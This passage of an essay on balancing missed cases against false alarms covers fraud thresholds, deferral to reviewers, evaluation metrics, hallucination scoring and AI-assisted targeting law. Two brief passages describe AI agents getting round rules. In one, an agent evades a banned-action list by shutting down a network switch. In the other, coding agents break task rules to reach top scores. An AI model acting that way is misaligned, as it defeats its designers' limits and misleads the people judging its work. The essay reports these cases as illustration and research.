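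The bank could use rule A on a random one in nine payments and rule B on the rest. This would block 100 on average, but the bank might struggle to justify choosing at random which rule applies to a customer's payment. A simpler option is to keep a copy of the model from each round and choose one that met the limit.

A count of false positives changes in jumps, but most training methods need quantities that change smoothly, so teams use a smooth approximation of the count. A model can then satisfy the approximate limit and break the real one. Even a model that meets the real limit on its training data may break it on new payments. Constrained training can produce a model that ranks cases better at the false positive levels that matter, but the team still has to set the final threshold and check it on held-out data.

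A designer can also set a floor on recall, with its own multiplier. If no model of this kind can reach both targets, which the feasibility test checks, both multipliers keep growing. This growth is a useful warning that the targets are too strict to meet together.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control also sets a cut on held-out data after training, but it makes a weaker promise in exchange for a less cautious threshold. People specify a measure of harm between 0 and 1 that never rises as the system becomes more cautious, along with a limit α on its average. If the harm is a false positive, the rule is to choose the lowest threshold that satisfies:

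(held-out false positives + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 in the numerator treats the next, unseen case as though it will be an error. With no held-out false positives at all, the rule needs n to be at least 1/α − 1. This is about a third of what the Neyman–Pearson guarantee needs:

| Ceiling | Held-out negatives for 95% confidence | Held-out negatives for an average guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 19 |
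| 1% | 299 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 999 |

The guarantee applies to the average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, including the choice of held-out cases, and not to the one threshold that a bank ends up using. With 500 held-out payments and a 5% limit, the rule allows 24 false positives, and there is about a 47% chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds 5%. That is hardly better than the obvious method that Tong and colleagues rejected. An organisation that will set one threshold and use it for a year should probably prefer the high-confidence version.

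Conformal risk control is useful because it can limit harms other than yes-or-no errors. For example, a scan-reading system may mark only part of a tumour, and a hospital could limit the average share of the tumour's area that the system leaves unmarked.

Both guarantees assume that future cases resemble the held-out ones. Tong and colleagues list this as a limitation of their algorithm, which requires the cases in each class to be independent and drawn from the same distribution. Even a modest drift can push the false positive rate above its ceiling. If the scores of genuine payments rise by half a standard deviation, perhaps because more customers start shopping abroad, a false positive rate of 5% becomes about 13%, and a rate of 0.1% becomes about 0.5%. A change in how common fraud is would not break the ceiling by itself, since the ceiling concerns only genuine payments. New methods of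 fraud could lower recall without affecting the ceiling.

### A strict order of priority

Some objectives only rank the two demands, so the optimiser compares policies on the first and uses the second to break ties. If exclusion comes first, a threshold that wrongly blocks 9,899 payments beats one that wrongly blocks 9,900, even if it lets through a thousand more frauds. When some legitimate payments score as high as the highest-scoring frauds, any threshold that blocks fraud also blocks legitimate payments, so the winning policy is to block nothing. If completeness comes first, the optimiser ends up blocking everything.

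A priority order works better when each demand is a ceiling on an error rate rather than a quantity to minimise. Tong and colleagues sketch a version for three diagnoses: a more dangerous cancer, a less dangerous one and a benign tumour. They use held-out patients with the dangerous cancer to set a threshold that limits how often the system misses it, then set a threshold for the milder cancer in the same way. The system tests each new patient for the dangerous cancer first. When the two cancers look alike, this test also flags some patients with the milder one. These errors can push the milder cancer's error rate above its ceiling, so the order of the tests determines which ceiling holds.

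### A hard exclusion list

Like the no-strike list described earlier, an exclusion list blocks any action on named cases, whatever score the model gives them. For the agent that isolates infected computers, the list would name the protected servers.

A list of protected items can have missing or outdated entries, as happened with one database of protected sites. Lookups can also fail, because matching names, addresses or coordinates is a classification task with its own errors. For example, if a protected server's network address changes, the agent may find no match and isolate the server.

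Adding a list of protected machines after training can also reduce completeness without anyone noticing, because the model's test results stay the same. Suppose the agent may isolate 100 machines a day and 30 of its top 100 choices are protected. Unless it moves on to the next 30 machines, it isolates only 70.

If the agent trains with the list of banned actions in place, it may learn to get around the list. An agent that earns reward for stopping an infection and can't isolate a protected server might shut down the network switch that the server depends on. The designers presumably wanted to prevent the effect of isolating the server, but the list bans only that one action. They could add shutting down the switch to the list, but then they would have to think of every other action with the same effect.

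### Leaving some cases undecided

All of these forms can include a third option besides acting and not acting, which is to defer the case to a person or another test.

Suppose again that a blocked customer costs 10 and a missed fraud costs 100, and that a review costs 2 and always gives the right answer. If p is the probability of fraud, letting a payment through has an expected cost of 100p, and blocking it has an expected cost of 10(1 − p). The bank should defer the payment for review when both are greater than 2, which is when p is between 2% and 80%. The system lets through payments below this range and blocks those above it. If a review cost more than about 9.1, no payment would be worth reviewing.

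Organisations often have a fixed number of reviewers instead of a price per review. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) sets a lower and an upper threshold so that the number of cases between them stays within the number that reviewers can handle. If the only aim is to make as many correct decisions as possible, the value of reviewing a case is the smaller of p and 1 − p, where p is the probability that the case is positive, so reviewers should see the cases with p closest to 0.5.

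That advice changes when the errors have different costs. At the bank's costs, a review saves the smaller of 100p and 10(1 − p). The saving peaks at 9.1, when the probability p is 0.091, the same as the cost-based threshold. Reviewing a payment at 0.5 saves only 5, so a bank that sent its reviewers the cases nearest 0.5 would waste much of their time.

Muric and Minton's main formula maximises the number of true positives within the budget. Because they assume perfect reviewers, a qualifying case counts equally whether the system acts on it or a reviewer finds it. The total therefore depends only on the lower threshold, and a system could maximise it by acting on every case and sending none to review. They also mention maximising total correct decisions instead, which would rule this out.

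In the million-case example, deferral can combine the looser threshold's high recall with the strict threshold's low false positive rate. The system acts on everything above the strict threshold and sends the 40,500 cases between the two thresholds to reviewers. If the reviewers make no mistakes, recall is 99% and the false positive rate is 1%. But they have to read 45 cases for each of the 900 positives they find, and at three minutes a case the whole review takes 2,025 hours.

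Reviewers also make errors. If they confirm 90% of the qualifying cases and wrongly confirm 5% of the others, recall is 98.1% and the false positive rate is 1.2%, which is still much better than either threshold alone. This result depends on the reviewers' own recall and false positive rate, which somebody has to measure.

### Deferring decisions about donor kidneys

In the United States, a kidney from a deceased donor is offered to patients in a fixed order of priority. Some kidneys are refused repeatedly until they deteriorate, and nearly 30% of recovered kidneys never reach a patient. The organisations that place them can offer a kidney out of sequence when they expect the normal process to fail, but this bypasses people higher on the list. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that recommends which kidneys to offer out of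 sequence.

For Pollack and colleagues, a qualifying case is a hard-to-place kidney, meaning one that nobody accepts within the first 100 offers. They treat keeping such a kidney in the sequence as twice as bad as needlessly taking an easy one out. By the cost formula, a kidney should leave the sequence when it has at least a one-in-three chance of being hard to place. The ratio of two is an adjustable preference that they did not derive from evidence about harm, and they recommend further work on how to elicit it.

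Two simple models, a decision tree and a set of rules from a random forest, estimate this chance with a 99% confidence interval. A model recommends an action only if its whole interval lies on one side of the threshold. The system defers when neither model recommends an action or when the two disagree. A kidney close to the threshold still gets a decision if the models have enough data on similar kidneys, whereas a fixed band around the threshold would defer it regardless.

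On 21,574 kidneys that the models had not seen, the system decided 93.5% of cases and deferred 6.5%. Pollack and colleagues also ran a stronger but less transparent model on all of them:

| Recommendation | Share of kidneys | Accuracy of the simple models | Accuracy of the stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models agreed | 79.4% | 84.9% | 85.3% |
| Only the tree recommended | 7.8% | 56.5% | 65.8% |
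| Only the forest rules recommended | 6.4% | 60.6% | 65.3% |
| Deferred | 6.5% | None | 70.4% |

The deferred cases were harder to predict than those on which the two simple models agreed. But the stronger model did even worse on the 14% of kidneys where only one simple model made a recommendation than on the deferred cases, and the system decided those 14% without sending them to reviewers. Deferring them too would have roughly tripled the reviewers' workload, to about a fifth of all kidneys.

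Pollack and colleagues then had an AI agent compare the system's 113 rules with medical literature. The agent suggested keeping 62, sending 43 to physicians and reversing eight. Following that advice would lower the share of kidneys eligible for automatic decisions from 93.5% to 81%.

The system flagged 70% of the better-quality kidneys that had historically gone to waste. The test was retrospective, so it can't show that patients would have accepted those kidneys. It also didn't test human reviewers, because the stronger model decided the deferred cases. The 6.5% figure measures only how much work the system hands over, not how well anyone would do it.

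### Whether advice improves human decisions

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that gives some direct evidence on how people decide with a model's help. The trial covered 1,891 first-arrest cases in which a judge chose between cash bail and release without a deposit. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and criminal history.

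A false positive was cash bail for someone who would not have committed a new crime if released without a deposit. A false negative was a release without a deposit that ended in a new crime. Nobody can directly observe the false positives, because nobody knows what those people would have done if released without a deposit. Randomisation still makes it possible to compare false positives between the two groups, because the share of people who would not reoffend should be the same in both. If the judge releases more of these people without a deposit in one group, that group must have correspondingly fewer false positives.

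Seeing the score made the judge agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often, but the recommendations had no significant effect on either error or on the overall error rate.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that letting the score decide alone would have imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bail, with no clear difference in false negatives. They then compared the two options under different assumptions about how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative, from 0.01 to 100 times as bad. The judge was clearly better when a false positive was at least 1.78 times as bad. Below that, neither was clearly better.

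These are interim results from one county, and the score is a simple formula. Llama 3, a language model much weaker than today's, also recommended more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed. A better model might give more useful advice. Still, the trial is a reason not to assume that a person with a model will outperform the person alone. Designers of deferral schemes often make this assumption when they show reviewers the model's opinion.

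### A cancelled alarm in Baltimore County

Even a correct review can fail to stop a wrongful action. In 2023, Baltimore County's schools in Maryland began using Omnilert, an AI system that searches security camera footage for guns. Under the district's procedure, trained safety staff review each alert and either validate it and call the police, or cancel it. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes an earlier check, in which the company's own staff review alerts above a set threshold before school staff receive them.

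On October 20, 2025, the system flagged a student who was eating crisps outside Kenwood High School after football practice. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline:

- At 7:04 p.m., Omnilert issued the alert.
- By 7:06 p.m., two school safety officials and a police department official had reviewed and cancelled it.
- At 7:17 p.m., the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours.
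- At 7:23 p.m., police arrived in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Police drew their guns on the student. According to a lawsuit that he and three friends later filed, officers ordered all four teenagers to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them.

The deferral step had worked as designed, since the reviewers reached the right answer within two minutes. But the alert also went to people who were not reviewing it. The Banner reported that Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education found that 15 people had received it, five from the school system and 10 from the police. The district says it sends these copies for awareness only, but any recipient could still call someone in response. The principal opened the alert on a phone and enlarged the image. In that view, a user could overlook the text message announcing the cancellation, and the principal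 noticed it only after police had cleared the school grounds.

The usual formulas for deferral assume that one reviewer's answer is final. In Baltimore County, a cancellation stopped the response only if everyone who had seen the alert knew about the cancellation and respected it. If each of 15 people had an independent 1% chance of acting on a cancelled alert, about 14% of cancelled alerts would still lead to a call to the police. The real chance was evidently much lower, given that staff had received thousands of alerts, but it rises with each additional person who receives them. Requiring several people to agree before anyone calls the police would reduce false positives, but it would also add delay and create more chances to dismiss a real gun.

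The inspector general also found that fewer than 1% of alerts had required a call to the police. A reviewer who cancelled every alert without looking would therefore be right more than 99% of the time. A reviewer's accuracy on ordinary alerts is almost no evidence of whether that person would recognise a real gun. The district would have to mix in test images of guns to find out. This is separate from the problem of staff receiving more alarms than they can answer.

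The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train executive staff and police twice a year. The students' lawyers focus more on how police respond. They call for dispatch systems to log cancellations automatically and for dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending officers, according to *Omnilert*, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's page about the lawsuit filed in November 2026. They also want the designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation.

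## How summary metrics hide the trade

In the million-case example, a bank that chose its fraud detection system by accuracy would pick one that never acts over one that catches 90% of the qualifying cases. The system that never acts is right about 990,000 cases, so its accuracy is 99.0%. The other system, which uses the strict threshold, makes 1,000 false negatives and 9,900 false positives, so its accuracy is 98.91%.

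Accuracy also barely constrains recall. In a million cases with a base rate of 1%, 98.91% accuracy means 10,900 errors. Recall is 100% if all of those errors are false positives, and zero if they include all 10,000 qualifying cases.

The same systems rank differently under other summary metrics. The table also reports F1, which combines precision and recall, and net benefit, which credits correct actions and subtracts false positives at a stated relative weight.

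| | Act on nothing | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.00% | 98.91% | 95.04% |
| F1 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Net benefit, cost ratio 10 | 0 | 0.0080 | 0.0050 |
| Net benefit, cost ratio 100 | 0 | 0.0089 | 0.0094 |

Accuracy favours doing nothing and F1 favours the strict threshold, while the choice under net benefit depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. All three metrics rely on some weighting of these two errors, but only net benefit requires the user to state it.

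### Regret and the costs inside accuracy

Flores and colleagues put the common metrics on one scale by expressing each of them through regret, the cost of a system's errors compared with perfect decisions. They set the cost of a false positive at c and the cost of a false negative at 1 − c, so the cost ratio is (1 − c) ÷ c. With a base rate of π, the regret per case is:

R(c) = c × (1 − π) × false positive rate + (1 − c) × π × (1 − recall)

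If the scores are accurate probabilities, regret is lowest when the threshold equals c. This is a shorter form of the earlier cost formula.

Accuracy equals 1 − 2R(½), so it measures regret only at the point where both errors count equally. In cancer screening, that means treating a missed cancer as no worse than a needless treatment. For the million cases, doing nothing beats the strict threshold only if a miss is less than 1.1 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 10 times as bad, doing nothing is as bad as 100,000 false alarms, and the strict threshold is as bad as 19,900.

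### F1 and its moving cost ratio

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out as:

F1 = 2 × true positives ÷ (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

The F1 formula does not include true negatives. If the bank processed another nine million genuine payments and correctly left them all alone, accuracy would rise from 98.91% to 99.89%, while F1 would stay at 0.62. This is why people often prefer F1 when qualifying cases are rare.

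F1 still implies how bad a miss is relative to a false positive. Acting on one more case with probability p of qualifying adds an average of 2p to F1's numerator and 1 to its denominator. That raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.62, the break-even probability is 0.31, which implies that a miss is 2.2 times as bad as a false positive. At an F1 of 0.2, the break-even probability is 0.1, and a miss counts as 9 times as bad. A team that tunes its threshold to maximise F1 therefore treats misses as relatively worse when its model is weak, even though a missed fraud does the same harm.

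F1 also depends on the base rate. With recall at 90% and the false positive rate at 1%, F1 is 0.90 if one case in 10 qualifies, 0.62 if one in 100 does and 0.15 if one in 1,000 does. In *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, Nikolopoulos (2025) ran simulations with event probabilities from 1% down to one in a million. The thresholds that maximised F1, accuracy and similar scores moved towards always raising the alarm or never raising it.

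Nikolopoulos proposes scores that use only recall, the false positive rate and a stated tolerance for false alarms, so the base rate has no effect on them. These scores suit institutions that consider a missed event worse the rarer it is, as Nikolopoulos argues many do. But if a bank loses the same amount from each missed fraud however rare fraud is, it should act on fewer borderline payments as fraud becomes rarer. A score that ignores the base rate would then lead the bank to act on too many.

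### AUC and the model's own weights

AUC is the chance that a random qualifying case scores higher than a random non-qualifying one, with ties counting as half. It needs no threshold, so it can look free of any judgment about costs. A 2009 result by the statistician David Hand, which Flores and colleagues restate, shows that this is not so. If the scores are accurate probabilities:

AUC = 1 − (average of R(c) over the model's own scores) ÷ (2π(1 − π))

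That average is calculated by using each case's score in turn as c and finding the regret at that threshold. This gives the most weight to the cost ratios that match the scores the model happens to give most often.

Suppose one fraud model gives 90% of payments a 0.1% chance of being fraudulent and the rest a 9.1% chance. Its AUC puts 90% of the weight on a missed fraud costing 999 times as much as a false alarm, and 10% on it costing 10 times as much. A second model gives 99% of payments a 0.5% chance and the rest a 50.5% chance, so its AUC puts nearly all the weight on a ratio of 199. Both sets of scores are consistent with 1% of payments being fraudulent. A bank that compares the two AUCs is judging each model by a different set of costs, neither of which the bank chose.

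AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, so it misses the kind of distortion that class weights can cause. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that AUC describes how a model would perform after perfect calibration, so it can overstate how well the model will do in a clinic.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, give an example in which the model with the higher AUC does worse. They had AI coding agents improve a program that predicts late flights. They took two of the resulting models, with AUCs of 0.7695 and 0.7471, and worked out what each would do for a team that handles a million cases a month, 1% of them positive, and can review only a fixed number. A false alarm costs the team $10 and a miss costs $100.

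| Monthly review budget | 5,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives found with an AUC of 0.7695 | 562 | 1,351 | 3,714 |
| Positives found with an AUC of 0.7471 | 603 | 1,287 | 3,462 |
| Monthly gain from using the model with the higher AUC | −$4,501 | $7,031 | $27,665 |

With 5,000 reviews, the false positive rate is about 0.45%. AUC averages recall over every false positive rate from zero to 100%, so the part of the curve this team would use covers less than half a percent of that range. A model can be worse there and still have the higher AUC. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka call the example illustrative. They selected and scored both models on the same data, and they assume that only the base rate would differ in use, so the dollar figures are not a forecast.

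The same experiment shows that a score can hide a rule violation. The task rules required agents to train only on the training file and prohibited them from computing features from the batch of flights they were predicting. Ten of the 312 runs in the main set broke one of these rules, including the seven with the highest AUCs. Excluding those ten runs lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695. Because choosing by score alone would have selected a program that broke the rules, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recommend rejecting violations first and then ranking the remaining programs.

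### Brier score and net benefit

The Brier score, like the previous metric, is an average of regret. It is the average of (y − s)², where s is the score and y is 1 for a qualifying case and 0 otherwise, so lower is better. A bank with its threshold at c lets a fraudulent payment with score s through whenever c is above s, at a cost of 1 − c. Averaged over all values of c from 0 to 1, that cost is (1 − s)² ÷ 2. The same calculation gives s² ÷ 2 for a genuine payment. The Brier score is therefore twice the average regret, with every value of c weighted equally.

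Unlike AUC, the Brier score weights the possible error costs the same way for every model, but that weighting may not suit the task. Half of the weight goes to cases where blocking a customer is worse than missing a fraud. Only 8% goes to cases where missing a fraud is 10 to 100 times worse than blocking a customer.

The raw Brier score also looks good when qualifying cases are rare. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, a model that gives every payment a 1% chance of fraud scores 0.0099, close to the perfect score of zero, even though it can't distinguish between payments. Flores and colleagues suggest rescaling the score to 1 − Brier ÷ (π(1 − π)), where π is the base rate. The rescaled score is 0 for a model that always predicts the base rate and 1 for a perfect model. A Brier score of 0.1 at a base rate of 20% becomes 37.5%.

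Net benefit uses a single cost ratio, which the user has to choose. For N cases and a threshold t that follows from the ratio, it is:

net benefit = true positives ÷ N − (false positives ÷ N) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The last factor is one divided by the cost ratio. With a ratio of 10, the strict threshold in the million-case example has a net benefit of 0.009 − 0.0099 ÷ 10, or 0.00801. This is the same net benefit as catching 8,010 frauds without blocking any genuine payments. Blocking everything has a net benefit of −0.089. At any given cost ratio, net benefit ranks systems in the same order as regret.

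### Which numbers researchers report

Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to examine 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Among papers with yes-or-no classifiers, 55.8% reported accuracy at ICML, a general machine learning conference, and 61.3% did at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability. At CHIL, a health conference, 78.8% reported AUC and 33.6% reported accuracy. Brier score and log loss appeared in fewer than 15% of papers overall and in fewer than 5% at ICML.

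Flores and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly use metrics that do not suit the decisions their models will support. In their view, accuracy is suitable only when different kinds of error are known to be equally harmful, and AUC is suitable for allocating a fixed but unknown number of places, such as beds in an intensive care unit. Most real systems instead decide each case separately, without certainty about how harmful each kind of error is, so a metric closer to the Brier score would suit them better.

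The percentages are less certain than their decimal places suggest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model than Haiku, confirmed the general pattern, but it read only the papers Haiku had identified, so it could not find any that Haiku had missed. People checked only a handful of papers and found the counts for accuracy and AUC good, but some decisions about precision and recall were judgment calls. The review also counted the metrics that papers mentioned, so a paper that reported accuracy alongside both error rates would still add to accuracy's total.

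### Language models that guess

Tests of language models can conceal the same trade. A model can answer correctly, answer wrongly or decline to answer. Completeness means answering every question it can get right, and exclusion means never giving a false answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
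|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |

The older model, o4-mini, is two percentage points more accurate than the newer one, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. If a correct answer adds 1 to the score and a wrong one subtracts λ, the newer model scores 0.22 − 0.26λ and o4-mini scores 0.24 − 0.75λ. o4-mini scores higher only when λ is below about 0.04, meaning that a wrong answer does less than about a twenty-fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good.

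Tests that give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else reward guessing. A model that does not know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, but scores 0 if it declines to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that declining is never the best choice under this scoring. They found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined were graded this way, and they argue that models keep guessing because developers optimise for such tests. The proof does not measure how much of the guessing in real models comes from the scoring.

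In a later experiment, reported in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four leading models answer each of 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and decline whenever the same model judged the two answers inconsistent. This useful safeguard reduced wrong answers, but it also reduced correct ones, so a team that selected on accuracy alone would reject it.

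They propose stating the penalty in the question. A test might tell the model that a mistake loses 9 points, a correct answer earns 1 and declining earns 0, so the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. This threshold, λ ÷ (1 + λ), is the same as the one for reward penalties in training. When the test stated its scoring rule, GPT-5-mini outscored o4-mini. Stating the penalty also lets a model do well at several penalties instead of having to commit to a single level of caution.

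A fixed penalty still counts a wrong answer about a pop song the same as a wrong answer about a drug dose. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each of its 15,000 questions its own penalty for a wrong answer, L. Half of the questions have answers, and the model should refuse the other half because they lack information or rest on a false premise. A correct answer or a proper refusal earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and a needless refusal loses 2. On an answerable question, the model should therefore answer when its chance of being right is at least (L − 2) ÷ (1 + L), which is 70% when L is 9.

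They tested 20 models and summarised each with UtilityAUC, a score from 0 to 1 that averages these gains and losses as the evaluator keeps more or fewer of the model's preferred answers. Qwen3.5 Plus, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiMo V2.5 all answered between 60% and 61% of the answerable questions correctly, but their UtilityAUCs were 0.76, 0.82 and 0.75. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% correctly and GPT-5 answered 61%, but GPT-5 had a slightly higher UtilityAUC (0.735 against 0.730) because it refused 80% of the questions that called for refusal, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 62%.

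Extra reasoning could widen the gap between accuracy and utility. With reasoning on, MiMo V2.5 gained 13 points on answerable questions but lost 24 on questions it should have refused, and its UtilityAUC fell from 0.75 to 0.69.

UtilityAUC is also a single number that depends on how heavily each error is penalized. Language models judged how serious each error would be, and on a sample of 1,500 questions their ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with a human one. The researchers chose the penalty for a needless refusal. The order of the models changed little for penalties between 0.5 and 4, but it changed substantially from 16 upwards, where models that attempt more questions gain. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is too small to carry much weight, while the difference between models with equal accuracy is better evidence.

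All such tests also require a judgment about which answers are correct, and that judgment is subject to two kinds of error of its own. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) reviewed 67 papers on measuring language models' uncertainty. Of these, 61 used an automated judge to mark the answers, and only 14 of those 61 checked the judge against human judgments.

They then compared human and automated marking on 300 questions, using four language models and seven measures of confidence. For each measure, they computed the AUC, here the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. With poor automated judges, the best measure often fell to between fourth and sixth place. For one model on ambiguous questions, the measure that ranked first under human marking ranked 1.4 on average with good judges and 6.4 with bad ones. In another setting, however, the best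 measure stayed near the top whichever judge was used.

Random marking errors would mostly shrink the differences between measures. If a judge flips 10% of the marks at random and half the answers are correct, an AUC of 0.90 falls to 0.82 and one of 0.60 falls to 0.58, so the order stays the same. The order can change when the errors are related to confidence, for example if a judge tends to reject long correct answers and one measure gives long answers high confidence. Ilia and Aziz found that a judge's F1 only roughly predicted how much its errors distorted the comparison. Two judges with the same F1 can make different mixtures of errors, and those mixtures can favour different measures.

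### Averaging over groups

Every measure so far can also hide how the errors fall on different people. Suppose that 5% of the payments in the million-case example come from a small group of customers, perhaps recent immigrants with short credit histories. At the strict threshold, the results might divide like this:

| | Large group | Small group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
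| Frauds caught | 8,800 | 200 | 9,000 |
| Recall | 92.6% | 40.0% | 90.0% |
| Genuine payments | 940,500 | 49,500 | 990,000 |
| Genuine payments blocked | 4,950 | 4,950 | 9,900 |
| False positive rate | 0.5% | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| Precision | 64.0% | 3.9% | 47.6% |

The overall figures are the same as in the original example, but the small group suffers half of all the wrongful blocks, and the system misses most of the fraud against that group. The overall false positive rate is an average weighted by the number of genuine payments, so a group that makes 5% of those payments could have a rate of nearly 20% while the overall rate stayed below 1%.

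A separate threshold for the small group would only trade one of these errors for the other. The model is worse at telling fraudulent payments from genuine ones in this group, so the bank needs better evidence about those customers or has to send more of their payments to reviewers.

AUC can mislead even further, because many of the pairs it compares include one payment from each group. For example, suppose two groups of equal size have fraud rates of 10% and 0.1%, and a model gives every payment in the first group the same high score and every payment in the second the same low score. The model's overall AUC is 0.76, but its AUC within either group is 0.5, no better than chance, because its scores only reflect which group a customer belongs to.

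Checking each group separately takes more data than checking the total. A random test sample of 10,000 payments would contain about 100 frauds, enough for a rough estimate of overall recall. Only about five of those frauds would come from the small group, so even a recall of 40% for that group would be hard to establish.

### What single numbers are good for

Choosing one model out of many requires a way to rank them. If one has higher recall and another has a lower false positive rate, those two figures alone do not show which is better. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used AUC to compare 584 runs of coding agents, despite their own warning about it. Their flight task had no real operator and therefore no real cost ratio. AUC was sensitive enough to show that a larger language model improved the resulting programs by 0.0091 on average, even though identical runs typically varied by more than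 that.

Developers also often don't know the costs. A company may sell one fraud model to fifty banks, each with its own customers and losses, and a bank may revise its view of the costs after a bad year. Averaging over many cost ratios at least avoids tying the model to one of them. AUC has the further advantage of not depending on the base rate, as long as the mix of cases within each class stays the same. The flight data contained equal numbers of late and on-time flights, so accuracy or F1 measured on it would not have carried over to ordinary traffic.

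These are good reasons to use a single number for early comparisons, but weaker reasons to rely on one when deciding whether to deploy a model, because by then people usually know something about how harmful each type of error is. A bank may be unsure whether a missed fraud is 20 or 80 times as bad as a blocked customer, but it can be confident that the missed fraud is worse.

Flores and colleagues turn such partial knowledge into a metric by averaging regret only over a plausible range of c, from a to b. They replace every model score below a with a and every one above b with b, compute the Brier score, and subtract the Brier score a perfect model would get after the same replacements. The result is proportional to the average regret over that range.

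They applied this to models that predict breast cancer risk. Doctors may offer tamoxifen to women above a certain risk, but guidelines and studies put the threshold anywhere from 1.66% to 3%, which implies cost ratios between about 59 and 32. One of the four models had training settings aimed at a 2% threshold. It had the worst ordinary Brier score, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others, but the best score within the disputed range, at 0.000545 against 0.000662. Moderate changes to the range did not alter the ranking, but widening it towards all possible costs eventually made this model the worst again. Choosing the range is therefore also a judgment about costs, though doctors can see and dispute it.

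Decision curves avoid averaging altogether by plotting net benefit against the threshold, with extra lines for acting on everything and acting on nothing. For the two fixed settings in the million-case example, the highest line changes as follows:

| Break-even probability | Cost ratio | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01% | Above 9,405 | Act on everything |
| 0.01% to 2.2% | 44 to 9,405 | Loose threshold |
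| 2.2% to 47.6% | 1.1 to 44 | Strict threshold |
| Above 47.6% | Below 1.1 | Act on nothing |

Supporters of decision curves have criticised the Brier score for including cost ratios that no doctor would accept. Flores and colleagues agree with the criticism but argue that restricting the range of cost ratios answers it. A decision curve is enough when one model is best at every plausible threshold. When two curves cross inside the plausible range, a bounded average can rank the models, but only by assuming how likely each cost ratio is.

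The simplest safeguard is to report recall and the false positive rate at the threshold the system will use, along with the base rate and the same figures for each group large enough to measure. A reader can use these to calculate accuracy, F1, precision and the net benefit for any relative weighting of the two errors, but can't recover recall or the false positive rate from accuracy or AUC alone. The figures are only as reliable as the records behind them. A bank may never learn whether a payment it blocked was genuine, and a platform may count a wrongful removal only if the user appeals.

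## Military targeting: how demand for targets moves the threshold

Commanders want to find and strike every military target, and the law of war forbids them from attacking civilians. Several armed forces now use AI to help choose targets under both demands. The evidence on how well this works is poor, because militaries seldom disclose which strikes involved AI and much of what the public knows comes from unnamed officials.

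### The legal duty to verify

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and is neither civilian nor under special protection. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, notes that the duty to verify is probably also part of customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

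These articles require exclusion but not completeness, since they do not oblige an army to find every enemy position. Commanders want completeness, and the law lets them consider it when judging whether a precaution is "feasible". Lawyers usually take this word to mean practically possible, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. In Wolf's reading, an army must take a precaution when the benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantages, which can include delay, extra staff, danger to the army's own troops and real targets that escape. An army may therefore lawfully skip a check because it would let too many targets escape. It can't use the same argument to justify attacking civilians deliberately, because the ban on such attacks has no exception for military disadvantage.

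Wolf argues that if a method marks civilians as targets at an extremely high rate and human reviewers do not correct the errors, using it may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which the protocol forbids however useful the method is. For methods within that limit, Article 57 does not say how to weigh wrongly marking a civilian against missing a military target, so two commanders could read it in good faith and set very different thresholds.

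### From a class of targets to a person at an address

Wolf divides targeting with AI into stages, each of which can put a civilian on the target list:

1. **Legal qualification.** People decide which class of persons or objects they may lawfully attack, such as active members of an armed group.
2. **Choice of method.** They decide how to sort individuals into that class. Soldiers might do it on the ground, analysts might do it from files, or an AI system might propose names for a person to approve.
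3. **Choice of features.** They decide what evidence will count as a sign of membership.
4. **Classification.** The system proposes a target, and a person accepts or rejects it.
5. **Identification and location.** They find the person or object, which again means choosing a method and features.

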